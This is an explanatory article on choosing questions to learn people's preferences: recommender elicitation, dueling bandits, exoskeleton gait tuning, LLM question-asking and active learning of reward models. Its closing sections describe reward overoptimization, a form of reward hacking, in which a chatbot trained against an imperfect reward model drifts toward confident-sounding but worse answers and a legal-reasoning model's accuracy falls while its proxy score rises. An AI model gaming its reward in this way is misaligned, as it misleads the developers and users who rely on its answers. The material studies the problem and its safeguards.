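The result depends on people being able to ignore the options they don't want. Suppose instead that the person will spend six months in each of the two flats. A pair is then worth the average of its two flats, which is 6.1 for A and B and 5.6 for A and C. The best recommendation is now A and B, the pair from which the system learns nothing. The same problem arises with a playlist or a week of meals, where people use everything the system chooses. Viappiani and Boutilier make the related point that showing the options with the highest expected values gives the best set if people pick at random, which is an unrealistic assumption.

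A poor option can do harm even when people are free to ignore it, because they have to read about it and may lose confidence in the system. Showing A and C beats showing A alone by 2 points. If showing C loses 3 points in time and trust, the system should recommend A alone to someone who needs only one flat. But if the same person will come back for ten recommendations, what the system learns from one comparison could improve all of them. Exploitation and exploration then conflict, because the system must decide whether to give up 3 points now for a benefit spread over later visits. Regret in repeated comparisons measures the total loss from such choices.

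The number of options matters too. If the system can show three flats, then showing A, C and D is worth 10 both as a recommendation and as a question, since every type of person finds their favourite and the answer identifies their type. The result no longer applies if the question and the recommendation contain different numbers of options. A voice assistant that can suggest only one flat at a time will suggest A, but it has to offer a second flat to learn from a choice.

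Some questions don't offer an actual item the person could choose. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) studied partial comparisons, such as whether someone would rather watch a comedy or a drama. These can be easier to answer than a comparison of two cars with dozens of features, or of two films the person hasn't seen. If answers are error-free and the system has one question to ask, a partial comparison can't be more informative than the best pair of real options. It could still be better if people answer it more accurately or with less effort, but the system then has to make its recommendation separately.

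### When the system's beliefs are wrong

Both values depend on the probabilities the system assigns to each type of user. Suppose type 3 people actually make up half of all users and type 1 people only a fifth. A and C would then be worth 6.5 as a recommendation, and A and D would be worth 8.2. A system that still used the old probabilities would wrongly rate A and C best, both as a recommendation and as a question.

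Flat G, which no type in the model wants, is a harder case. The pair A and G is worth 6.6 both ways, so the system has no reason to show G. Showing G might reveal that the person has a dog, but neither formula includes this benefit. The system may need to explore here, but it can't calculate the value of doing so.

### Guarding against the worst case

Viappiani and Boutilier also extend minimax regret, the worst-case rule for systems without probabilities, to sets of options. For each type of person, a set's regret is how much less that type values the best flat in the set than their favourite flat. The set's score as a recommendation is the largest regret for any type. To score the set as a question, the system works out the smallest worst-case regret it could achieve after each answer, then takes the larger result. Lower scores are better in both columns below.

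| Pair | Worst regret as a recommendation | Worst regret after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 8 |
| A and C | 7 | 7 |
| A and D | 6 | 6 |
| B and C | 7 | 7 |
| B and D | 7 | 6 |
| C and D | 8 | 6 |

The best recommendation is again a best question, but now it is the pair A and D. With A and C, a type 3 person loses 7 points because the best they can get is C, which is worth 3. With A and D, the largest loss is the 6 points that a type 2 person gives up by taking A instead of C. The calculation does not account for type 3 people being the least common. The proof uses the same replacement step, but after each answer it uses the recommendation with the smallest worst-case loss instead of the one with the highest expected value. This version assumes that people never make mistakes.

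Viappiani and Boutilier tested the approach on 187 student rental listings with simulated users, who chose from three listings at a time. Methods that picked the three listings as a set to reduce worst-case regret found the best listing after about 25 questions on average, and could guarantee that it was the best after about 35. A method that showed the three listings with the lowest individual regrets needed 50 questions to reach the same guarantee. For the first 35, it reduced worst-case regret no faster than picking listings at random. As with A and B, the system may learn very little from a choice between options that look good separately.

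### Finding the best set

A system can check all six pairs of four flats, but 506 options make 127,765 pairs. Finding the best question directly is slow because the system has to search the whole catalogue for the best recommendation after each possible answer. Finding the best recommendation doesn't require a separate search for each answer, so the equivalence makes it faster to find a good question, even for a system that keeps its questions and recommendations separate. Viappiani and Boutilier reported computation times but didn't give the size of the sets.

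| Method | 187 options | 506 options |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search for the best question | 1,815 seconds | 2 weeks |
| Exact search for the best recommendation | 405 seconds | 2 days |
| Greedy search | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Query iteration | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

Exact search is still too slow for a conversation. It was faster in the 2020 experiments, but it took 98 seconds to find the best three listings out of 187.

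Query iteration repeats the replacement step from the proof until the set stops changing. Starting from B and C, it replaces B with A and reaches the best pair, A and C, worth 8.6, in one step. Starting from C and D, it moves to A and D, worth 8.2, and stops, because the system would recommend A to someone who picks A and D to someone who picks D. It can't reach C from there, because C is the best recommendation only if the system can rule out type 1 without also ruling out type 2, and neither answer about A and D does that. Starting from A and B is worse still, because the set shrinks to A alone and there is nothing left to ask.

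The starting set therefore matters. The system can choose it by taking the current best option, drawing a possible user at random from its beliefs, and adding that user's favourite. If the favourite is already in the set, the system draws again. In the example, this gives A and C 60% of the time and A and D 40%. If the system ran the search ten times and kept the best result, it would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing A and C.

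Greedy search builds the set one option at a time, each time adding the one that increases the set's value most. It starts with A, then adds C, which increases the value by 2.0 points, instead of D, which would increase it by 1.6. It can also miss the best pair. In the laptop example, it starts with a balanced laptop and ends with a pair worth 0.8, while the best pair is worth 1.0. But if people choose without error, greedy search is guaranteed to find a pair worth at least 75% as much as the best one. The guarantee for query iteration is only 50%.

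In practice both methods did much better than this. With the rental listings and error-free simulated users, greedy search performed almost as well as exact search, and the system found the best listing within about 10 to 15 pairwise questions. Query iteration did slightly worse there, but it did better in a test with 506 Boston homes and very noisy answers. Greedy search sometimes got stuck on the wrong home in that test, while query iteration kept improving when it started from the favourites of randomly drawn users. These tests favoured all the methods, because Viappiani and Boutilier drew the simulated users from the distribution that the system assumed.

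Query iteration still has to check every item in the catalogue at each step, which is slow for an online shop with a million products. Vendrov and colleagues avoid this by first allowing the options to be imaginary. In their largest test, 50 numbers described each book. Their method repeatedly adjusts the numbers for the options to make the question more valuable, which produces a comparison between imaginary books. It then replaces each imaginary book with the real one that the system would recommend if the person picked the imaginary one. If people choose without error, the theorem guarantees that this replacement never makes the question worse.

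With a million books and 500 simulated users representing the system's beliefs, the fastest version took about 0.9 seconds to find a pair and 1.0 seconds to find a set of five. Greedy search took 4.3 seconds for a pair and 17.6 for a set of five. The fastest version lost some quality on the book data, where its first question was worth about 0.076, compared with 0.089 for other methods. Its results became competitive when the search started from the favourites of randomly drawn users.

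### Looking more than one question ahead

The theorem gives the best question for a system that must make its recommendation after the next answer. Most systems can ask several questions, in which case the best first question may be a poor recommendation.

In the flats example this makes no difference. If people answer without error, two questions are enough to identify the person's type, and the first can be any pair except A and B. The problem appears in a larger example with four equally likely types. Each type wants to live in a different town, and two of the towns are in the north and two in the south. A flat in the right town is worth 10, and a flat in any other town is worth 0. There is also a flat in the northern countryside, worth 1 to both northern types and 0 to the others, and one in the southern countryside, worth 1 to both southern types and 0 to the others. People who like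 two flats equally pick at random.

| First pair shown | Value as a recommendation | Value after one question | Value after two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flats in two towns | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| The two countryside flats | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Almost nobody wants a countryside flat, but a person's choice between the two countryside flats shows whether they prefer the north or the south. The second question can then offer flats in the two towns in that half. If the system starts with two town flats instead, it satisfies half of the types of person immediately but leaves the others harder to tell apart. When the system can ask only one question, the town flats are the best choice both as a recommendation and as a question. When it can ask two, it has to choose between offering better options now and making a better recommendation later.

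Vendrov and colleagues found some signs of this problem when they simulated people choosing between pairs of films from a catalogue of 1,682. Exhaustive search for the question with the highest immediate value reduced regret fastest over the first two questions, then lost its lead. It needed six questions to reduce the average regret from just under 0.3 to 0.03, while a much simpler method, which showed the favourites of two randomly drawn users, needed five. The difference is only one question, but the exhaustive search took more than a day, so it would not have been worth the time even if the two methods had tied. Vendrov and colleagues think it slowed down because it looked only one question ahead.

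Viappiani and Boutilier saw a similar pattern in an invented catalogue of 81 items. After about 20 questions, the sets with the lowest worst-case regret fell behind those from query iteration. Their explanation is different, however. Many sets in that catalogue had the same worst-case regret, so the exact method couldn't identify the most informative one. Query iteration improves the recommendation after every possible answer, including those that don't affect the worst case.

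Planning a whole sequence of questions is difficult because the number of possibilities grows quickly. With only 20 items, three questions and their answers can form about 55 million different sequences. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method also used in the Go program AlphaGo. Before each question, the system simulates many possible continuations, most of them starting with the questions that have led to good results so far. When its computing time runs out, it asks the question with the highest average result. Each simulated answer requires a new estimate of the person's preferences, so the paper also introduces an approximate update that takes less than a second.

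Wang and colleagues report that, in computer tests with a limited number of rounds, their method reduced uncertainty more than simpler ways of choosing questions. This supports planning ahead when the aim is to describe someone's preferences as fully as possible. It is weaker evidence that planning leads to better recommendations, because their system scores a question by how much it narrows the range of plausible preferences. A question can therefore score highly even if its answer leaves the recommended option unchanged.

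## Learning the most, or learning what changes the choice

Some systems never reach a final recommendation. A food-delivery app that suggests two restaurants every evening learns from each choice, but each pair is also that evening's recommendation. Researchers call this the dueling bandit problem, where "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. In the ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one machine and sees how much it pays, while in the dueling version it picks two options each time and sees only which one wins.

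*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes two possible goals for the learner. One is to find the best option in as few comparisons as possible, with every comparison counting equally. The other is to keep total regret low while learning, and here a comparison between poor options adds more regret than one between good options.

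### Counting the cost of a pair

Suppose a type 2 person sees flats A and C. C is worth 10 to them and A is worth 4, so the regret is 0 for C and 6 for A. Weak regret counts only the better flat, so it is 0 for this pair. "Strong regret" has no settled meaning. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, averages the two options, which gives 3. Busa-Fekete and colleagues count the worse one, which gives 6. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, count 1 for every pair except the best option shown twice, which gives 1 here.

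Showing C beside C has no regret under any of these definitions, but it teaches the system nothing. The person can only pick C.

The system can calculate each pair's expected regret before it learns the person's type. Every type's favourite is worth 10, so the expected regret is 10 minus the expected value of what counts.

| Pair | Regret averaged over both flats | Regret for the better flat |
|---|---|---|
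| A and A | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| A and B | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| A and C | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| A and D | 5.4 | 1.8 |

If both flats count, the system does best in the short run by showing A twice. Showing C as the challenger loses an extra point, which the system can recover only by making better recommendations later. If only the better flat counts, A and C are both the best pair to show and the most useful question to ask. In a single round, exploration and exploitation conflict only because the flat the person doesn't take also counts.

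Whether the rejected option should count depends on how it affects the person. Chen and Frazier argue that a customer of a food-delivery app loses nothing as long as their favourite restaurant is on the screen. But a search company can compare two ranking algorithms by mixing their results on one page and seeing which algorithm's result the user clicks first. That user would have been better off if every result had come from the better algorithm, so both options count.

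### Keeping the winner on the screen

The two kinds of regret lead to very different totals over many rounds. Chen and Frazier's Winner Stays algorithm keeps a tally of wins minus losses for each option. It shows the two options with the highest tallies and breaks ties in favor of those it has just shown.

Suppose a type 2 person answers without error, and the algorithm starts with A and B. A wins, so its tally rises to 1 and B's falls to −1. C and D are tied on 0, and the algorithm picks C at random as A's next opponent. C beats A twice, which takes C to 2 and A to −1, and then beats D. From then on C has the highest tally, so every pair includes it. If only the better flat counts, the person loses 6 points in the first round and nothing after that. If both count, the person keeps losing points, an average of 3.5 a round, because C's opponents are always worse.

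Chen and Frazier prove that even when people make mistakes, the expected number of rounds that leave out the best option stays below a fixed limit, however long the process runs. If a round avoids regret only when the algorithm shows the best option twice, no algorithm can guarantee such a limit, because total regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The fixed limit can still be high. With four options, the formula gives about 59 rounds if the person picks the better option of any pair at least 90% of the time, and about 800 if they do so at least 73% of the time. These are upper bounds, so the real number may be much lower, but they show how much harder it is to learn from close comparisons. The formula also assumes that the options have a consistent order from best to worst. A group's choices may not have such an order, since majorities can prefer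 A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Rules for choosing the next pair

The simplest rule, a greedy one, is to show the two options with the highest expected values. In the example these are A and B, and the system learns nothing.

Double Thompson sampling extends Thompson sampling, which Parapar and Radlinski used to pick film genres. The extended method draws two plausible models at random from the system's beliefs and shows the option each rates highest. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) adapted it from *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016) to choose pairs of chatbot answers. If both models rate the same answer highest, the adapted version redraws the second model.

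In the flats example, the system draws type 1 half the time and shows A, draws type 2 30% of the time and shows C, and otherwise shows D. With the redraw, it shows A and C about 51% of the time, A and D about 33%, and C and D about 16%. It never shows B, because B is nobody's favourite.

Without the redraw, the system would show the same flat twice 38% of the time, and this would rise as it learned, to at least 81% once it was 90% sure of the person's type. Duplicates are useful if both options count, because the system explores less as it has less left to learn, but if only the better option counts, a duplicate wastes a place on the screen.

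An optimistic rule, also called an upper confidence bound rule, scores each option by what it might plausibly be worth. For example, the system can use a high percentile of each flat's value across the three types. At the 60th percentile, A scores 10 and B scores 9, while C and D score 3 and 2, so the system shows A and B. At the 75th percentile, C's score rises to 10, so C replaces B. At the 90th percentile, D's score also reaches 10. A higher percentile makes the system explore more.

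A system with no model of types can apply the same idea to records of wins. Suppose people have preferred A to C in 60 of 100 comparisons. The Hoeffding bound, a cautious formula that bandit researchers often use, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74% for the true rate at which people prefer A. Because the lower end is below 50%, an optimistic system keeps C as a candidate.

A maximum-information rule asks the question that should reduce the system's uncertainty the most. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, explain the calculation, which is

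expected information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the system already knew the person's preferences

The subtraction matters because some answers would be hard to predict even if the system already knew what it was trying to learn. In their example, a system is trying to guess a famous person. It can't predict whether this person prefers thrash metal to death metal, but it would be almost as unsure if it knew who the person was, so the question provides only 0.01 bits of information. Asking whether the person is European provides 0.80 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely and the person answers without error.

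A system can also finish learning before it starts recommending. According to Busa-Fekete and colleagues, most dueling bandit algorithms that try to limit regret search for the best option first and then show only that option. This works if the system knows how many rounds there will be. With 1,000 rounds and a maximum regret of 1 per round, the system can keep comparing until it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the wrong option. The possibility of a wrong choice then adds at most 1 to the expected total regret. A system that doesn't know when the person will leave can't set its error rate this way.

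### Informative answers that change nothing

The maximum-information rule treats all uncertainty as equally worth removing, which can be a mistake. Suppose type 1 is split into types 1a and 1b, which each have a probability of 0.25 and value flats A to D the same. Suppose there are also two poor flats, E and F. E is worth 1 to types 1a and 3, and 0 to the others. F is worth 1 to types 1b and 2, and 0 to the others.

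If people answer without error, 45% pick E over F and 55% pick F. The answer provides 0.99 bits of information, since it is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss. But A is the best recommendation either way, with an expected value of 6.44 after E and 6.73 after F. Comparing A with D is less informative because 80% of people pick A, but when someone picks D, the system changes its recommendation and gains 8 points.

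| Pair | Information | Improvement in the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.00 bits | 2.0 |
| E and F | 0.99 bits | 0 |
| A and D | 0.72 bits | 1.6 |

Both measures rank the comparison of A and C first. But if someone else has already rented C, the maximum-information rule asks about E and F, and the answer doesn't help the system choose. The question is also unpleasant to answer, because whichever of the two a person prefers is worth only 1 to them. Dwaracherla and colleagues mention a similar weakness in their maximum-information rule, which may refine the score of an answer that earlier feedback has already shown to be poor.

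The rule is not as bad as this example suggests, for two reasons. First, information with no immediate use may help later. While C is available, a person who picks E must be type 1a or 3, and the system can tell these apart by asking about A and D. A person who picks F must be type 1b or 2, and the system can tell these apart by asking about A and C. After two questions everyone gets their favourite flat, as they would if the system had started with A and D.

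The other reason is that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, and the calculation takes this into account. E and F are only one point apart for every type. Under the Bradley-Terry model, on the same scale as before, comparing them provides about 0.16 bits, while comparing A and D provides about 0.63. The danger is greater with questions that people can answer accurately but that don't affect what they should choose.

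### Learning preferences before running experiments

A separate learning phase makes sense when answers are quick but trying out an option is slow. An engineer designing a car may want it to be both light and safe, and testing each design may take a long time. Bayesian optimization is a method for choosing which design to test next, using a probabilistic model of how each design will perform. The engineer usually has to give it a formula that combines weight and safety into one score.

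*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) adds a phase in which the engineer compares pairs of results. The results can be hypothetical, so the engineer can answer without waiting for a test. The system then uses the learned preferences to choose which designs to test next.

Lin and colleagues choose the pair with the highest expected utility of the best option (EUBO), which is the average value of whichever result the person likes more. When people answer without error, this pair also has the highest value of information, much as in Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem. In the flats example, the pair A and C has an EUBO of 8.6, and the pair E and F has an EUBO of 1. The rule therefore avoids comparing two poor flats, however informative the comparison would be.

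Lin and colleagues tested the rule on simulated design problems, including vehicle safety and the design of a car cabin. Their simulated engineers picked the worse result 10% of the time. EUBO found designs at least as good as any alternative did. A maximum-information rule called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) was close behind when it considered only results that the system predicted were achievable. EUBO did worse when the researchers let it ask about results that no real design could produce.

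The researchers also compared three sessions of 25 questions, held between rounds of tests, with a single session of 75 questions after the first round. With EUBO, both schedules led to final designs that were about equally good, so an engineer could answer all the questions in one sitting, at least on these problems. But the simulated engineers' preferences never changed, and a real engineer's might after seeing more test results.

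*LILO* (2025), a paper on optimization with feedback in ordinary language, also reports small differences between rules. After nine trials of comparison-based optimization, a version of EUBO scored 0.865, BALD 0.854 and random selection 0.842. After 16 trials, EUBO and BALD were level at 0.939, and random selection had reached 0.919. Choosing comparisons for the information they provide can work badly in theory, as E and F show, but it lost little or nothing on these test problems.

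### Choosing a walking gait

In some applications people have to experience both options to compare them. A person wearing a robotic exoskeleton has to walk in a gait before they can judge it, so they put up with every uncomfortable gait the system tries. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, used a dueling bandit method to find comfortable gaits for Atalante, an exoskeleton that moves the wearer's hips, knees and ankles.

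Their method, CoSpar, keeps a probability distribution over how much the wearer would like each gait. It assumes that similar gaits feel similar, so an answer about one step length also changes the estimates for nearby ones. Before each trial, it draws a plausible set of preferences from this distribution and runs the gait that would be best under them. The wearer then compares the new gait with only the previous one, because people found it hard to remember more than two. The wearer can also suggest a change, such as a longer step, which the system records as an improvement on the gait just tried.

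Three people without mobility impairments each completed 20 trials, with 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. They then tried the gaits with the highest, a middling and the lowest score in the model, in random order and without knowing the model's predictions. All three people ranked the gaits in the same order as the model, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. This is good evidence that the model had learned something about each person, although telling the best gait from the worst is much easier than finding the best of several similar ones.

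CoSpar updates its estimate for every possible gait after each answer, so it becomes too slow with more than a few settings. Ten values for each of six settings would make a million gaits. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) solved this with a version called LineCoSpar. In each round, it draws a line in a random direction through the current best gait and considers only the gaits along that line and those already in its records. The random direction lets it explore, while the current best gait keeps the search close to settings the person likes.

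Six people who had never used an exoskeleton each completed 30 trials. The six settings were the length, duration, width and height of the steps, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. The researchers then began a test phase without telling the wearers. Each person compared the model's best gait with four random ones. Four people preferred the model's gait every time, one preferred it three times and one only once, so it won 20 of 24 comparisons.

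The random gaits in the test phase should be easy to beat, but the method apparently failed to beat them for one wearer. The researchers also didn't test whether people would have reached equally good gaits by comparing random pairs during the 30 trials. The experiment therefore supports learning gaits from comparisons, but it doesn't show how much the selection rule contributed.

The results show why a gait should suit the individual. A formula that favoured keeping the body's weight over the feet predicted all of one wearer's choices, while a formula that favoured a more dynamic way of walking predicted only 12.5% of them. For another wearer, the dynamic formula predicted every choice and the other formula predicted only half. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also learns from each wearer's live feedback, in part to avoid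 having to collect preference data from many people beforehand.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) introduces PEBOL, a system that asks yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether someone wants a film with patriotic themes. It does this to avoid asking people to compare items they don't know. A selection rule first picks an item from the catalogue. A language model then reads the item's description, chooses a feature it hasn't asked about and writes the question.

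A smaller language model then estimates how well every item in the catalogue fits the answer. PEBOL stores its belief about each item as two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. The item's expected score is α / (α + β). If the person says they want a children's film and the model gives *The Lion King* a 90% chance of fitting, the system adds 0.9 to α and 0.1 to β, which raises the film's expected score from 0.50 to 0.63. The score of a film with a 10% chance of fitting falls to 0.37.

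Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL on catalogues of 100 films, restaurants or recipes. In each test, a language model simulated 100 users, each of whom wanted one item. They scored the system by where this item appeared in its top ten recommendations: 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, 0.33 for third and so on, and 0 if it was missing. A random order would score about 0.03 on average. They compared PEBOL with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, which chose their own questions and recommendations from the full list of descriptions.

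| System after ten questions | Restaurants | Films | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBOL, best selection rule | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemini Pro alone | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

PEBOL used GPT-3.5 to write its questions, so the fairest test of the method is the comparison with GPT-3.5 alone. PEBOL scored about 50% higher for recipes and at least twice as high in the other two categories. The researchers suspected that language models alone would focus too much on preferences they had already found. In one conversation the researchers picked as an illustration, GPT-3.5 got a positive answer, asked a closely related question and then repeated it.

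However, the results don't show that careful exploration caused the improvement. Austin and colleagues tried five ways of picking the item: Thompson sampling, an optimistic rule, the greedy rule, the item with the most uncertain score, and random choice. The five methods' results overlapped considerably. Thompson sampling did well on restaurants and films for most of the conversation, but on recipes it did worse than the greedy, optimistic and most-uncertain rules. The optimistic rule behaved much like the greedy one.

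A simpler part of the system, a list telling the language model which features it had already used, made a clearer difference. Without it, the score with Thompson sampling fell from 0.27 to 0.16 on restaurants and from 0.18 to 0.14 on films. The list may also explain why the greedy rule did reasonably well. Even if the rule keeps picking the same item, the language model has to ask about a different feature each time, so the system still explores. Results with real users could differ, since each simulated user had only one favourite and knew its description.

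Choudhury and colleagues later built BED-LLM, a system that uses expected information to choose the question itself. The language model first lists many possibilities for what the system is meant to learn, such as the identity of a famous person or the films the user likes. It then discards those that conflict with the user's earlier replies. This step is necessary because even GPT-4o often suggested possibilities that the user had already ruled out. The model next proposes several questions, and the system asks the one with the highest expected information.

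In the guessing game 20 Questions, BED-LLM increased the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over prompting the language model to ask questions. It more than doubled the rate in over half of the tests and never reduced it. Choudhury and colleagues also report better film recommendations, including when a different language model played the user. The game is ideal for a rule that maximizes information, because its only aim is to identify the answer and anything that narrows the possibilities helps. A film recommender, by contrast, can learn a lot about someone's taste without changing which film it recommends.

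## How active learning of reward models differs from eliciting one person's preferences

Active learning of reward models takes many of its rules for choosing questions from preference elicitation, but the two differ in their aims and costs. A reward model has to learn more about people's preferences than a film recommender does, because developers use it to score whatever answers a chatbot produces during training.

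| | Eliciting one person's preferences | Active learning of a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences the system learns | The user's own | Those of a pool of labellers, combined in one model |
| What counts as success | The user gets an option they like | The reward model is accurate enough to train another system |
| Who bears the cost of a poor option | The user, who has to read it and might choose it | The developer, who pays for the label |
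| Where the options come from | Usually a fixed catalogue | A model whose outputs change as it learns |
| When questioning stops | The user accepts an option or leaves, or the system is sure enough of its recommendation | Usually when the labelling budget runs out |

Labellers choose on someone else's behalf. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues read one or two sentences about a task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of video clips. A person looking for a flat belongs to one of the three types, but a pool of labellers may include all three, so two labellers may sincerely give conflicting answers.

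The goal also affects which questions are worth asking. A system that has found the best flat for someone does not need to ask how they would rank the others. A reward model has to rank mediocre and poor answers too, because a chatbot may produce many of them early in training and improves by moving towards the better ones. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, note that a model can identify the best of three answers without being able to rank the other two. A comparison between two poor answers could help to train a chatbot, even though comparing the poor flats E and F did not immediately help the tenant.

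Unlike the flats in a catalogue, the behaviours a reward model rates change during training. In Christiano and colleagues' system, the robot or game-playing program kept learning while people compared clips of its recent behaviour, so the reward model had to rate behaviour that didn't exist when people gave the first labels. Results were worse when the researchers collected all the labels at the start. In Pong, for example, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the rallies went on indefinitely. Many experiments on active learning avoid this problem by choosing questions from a fixed set of pairs, which makes them more like a search through a catalogue than like real training.

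### What a poor option costs

A labeller doesn't have to use the responses they compare. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds over each comparison, so 700 comparisons took about 35 to 60 minutes. Comparing two terrible clips used no more of the budget than comparing two good ones. Exploration therefore uses up labels without making the labeller less satisfied, and the system can choose questions purely for what it will learn. Labels can still be expensive, as in Zhao and Jun's example of medical assistance, where each one may require expert knowledge.

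When a company asks its users to make the comparisons, the comparisons are again a burden on users. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a medicine, and it shows two answers and asks which is better. The person wanted one good answer and now has to read two. If the system included the second answer because its quality was uncertain, that answer may well be worse than the first.

Showing someone a worse answer in order to learn from the comparison matters more when they can't recognise that it is worse. A customer can ignore a restaurant they don't like, but people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, and they may act on the wrong one. In that case the system has to balance learning against giving the user good answers, for example with double Thompson sampling.

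### Accurate on average, wrong at the top

Even when labels are cheap and plentiful, a reward model can be right about most answers and wrong about the few it scores highest, and training then pushes the AI system toward those few. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt.

| Answer | How often the chatbot gives it | True quality | Reward model's score |
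|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. Answer 3 has far more of this feature than the others. If developers test the reward model on random pairs of different answers, it picks the better one 92% of the time, because nearly all the pairs are answers 1 and 2. But a chatbot trained only to maximize the score will end up giving answer 3, the worst of the three.

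Quality may improve before it falls. In best-of-n sampling, the system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The numbers above give the following averages.

| Answers generated | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

At first, generating more answers helps because answer 1 replaces answer 2. With 100 answers, the set usually includes answer 3, which then wins. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would not notice the problem.

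Researchers call this reward overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by optimizing against one learned reward model and measuring quality with a separate "gold" model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the two scores grew predictably as optimization became stronger. The main limitation, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also notes, is that the gold model was synthetic. The experiment therefore compared the learned score with another model's score rather than with a person's judgement.

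### How far the argument holds

The argument applies only to errors that change how the reward model ranks answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model which scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting the highest score does no harm. The paper also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and others, who found that quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the errors.

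It also assumes that training goes far enough to reach the bad answers. The usual safeguard, which Liu and colleagues describe, is a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. If τ is the strength of the penalty and training works perfectly, the result is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(score / τ)

In the example, a penalty of 0.1 keeps answer 3 below 4% of the chatbot's answers, and average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.82. With a weaker penalty of 0.005, answer 3 makes up 69% of the answers, and average quality falls to 0.55. The same reward model can therefore raise or lower quality, depending on how strong a penalty the developers choose.

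A recent case suggests that the danger remains. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studied a language model for legal reasoning during reinforcement learning with a proxy reward, a score that stands in for true quality. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. In a larger comparison on 320 examples, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only four wrong answers into correct ones. The answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. By step 45 the model had drifted very little, as measured by the quantity the usual penalty is based on, so a small drift does not guarantee safety. The study covers one model and one task, and its evidence is about imperfect scores in general, whether or not they come from human comparisons.

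Reward errors can also do harm without causing a dramatic decline. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some of these errors help training, but it also describes a less obvious kind that hurts it. If the reward model gives a bad answer a mediocre score, above the chatbot's current average but below the best answer's score, training can stall near the bad answer.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows another reason why accuracy is an incomplete test. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a chatbot poorly if its scores are almost identical, because the chatbot gets only a weak signal about which answers to favour. Accuracy still matters, because the paper also finds that more accurate models are usually harder to exploit.

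These results affect which labels a developer should buy. In the three-answer example, passive sampling would include answer 3 in only about 4% of pairs. A system that always compared the highest-scoring answer with another one would test answer 3 immediately, and labellers would tend to prefer the alternative. This is like showing a challenger beside the current best flat, except that here the current best option is the one in doubt. The developer has to keep correcting the reward model as the chatbot changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimization, but that each round helps less than the last.

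### Asking where the models disagree

Christiano and colleagues chose their questions by ensemble disagreement. Their system drew many pairs of clips, had each model in the ensemble predict which clip people would prefer, and asked about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If three models give the first clip a 90%, 80% and 10% chance of being preferred, the answer will show that at least one of them is badly wrong. If all three give it 50%, the system skips the pair because their predictions are the same.

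The researchers tested this rule by replacing it with random choice and keeping the rest of the system the same. In some tasks, the disagreement rule performed worse than random choice. This may be because the models' predictions disagree most about strange clips that have little bearing on how to do the task well. The researchers wrote that the system would ideally choose questions by their expected value of information.

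In the same year, Sadigh, Dragan, Sastry and Seshia introduced a method for robots in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) and used it to learn how people want a simulated car to drive. The reward was a weighted sum of features of the car's behaviour, so the system had to search a space of possible weights. Under their rule, volume removal, it asked the question that should eliminate the largest part of this space even if the person gave the less helpful answer. The system also created the driving clips for each question instead of picking them from a list. In simulations, it learned the reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions.

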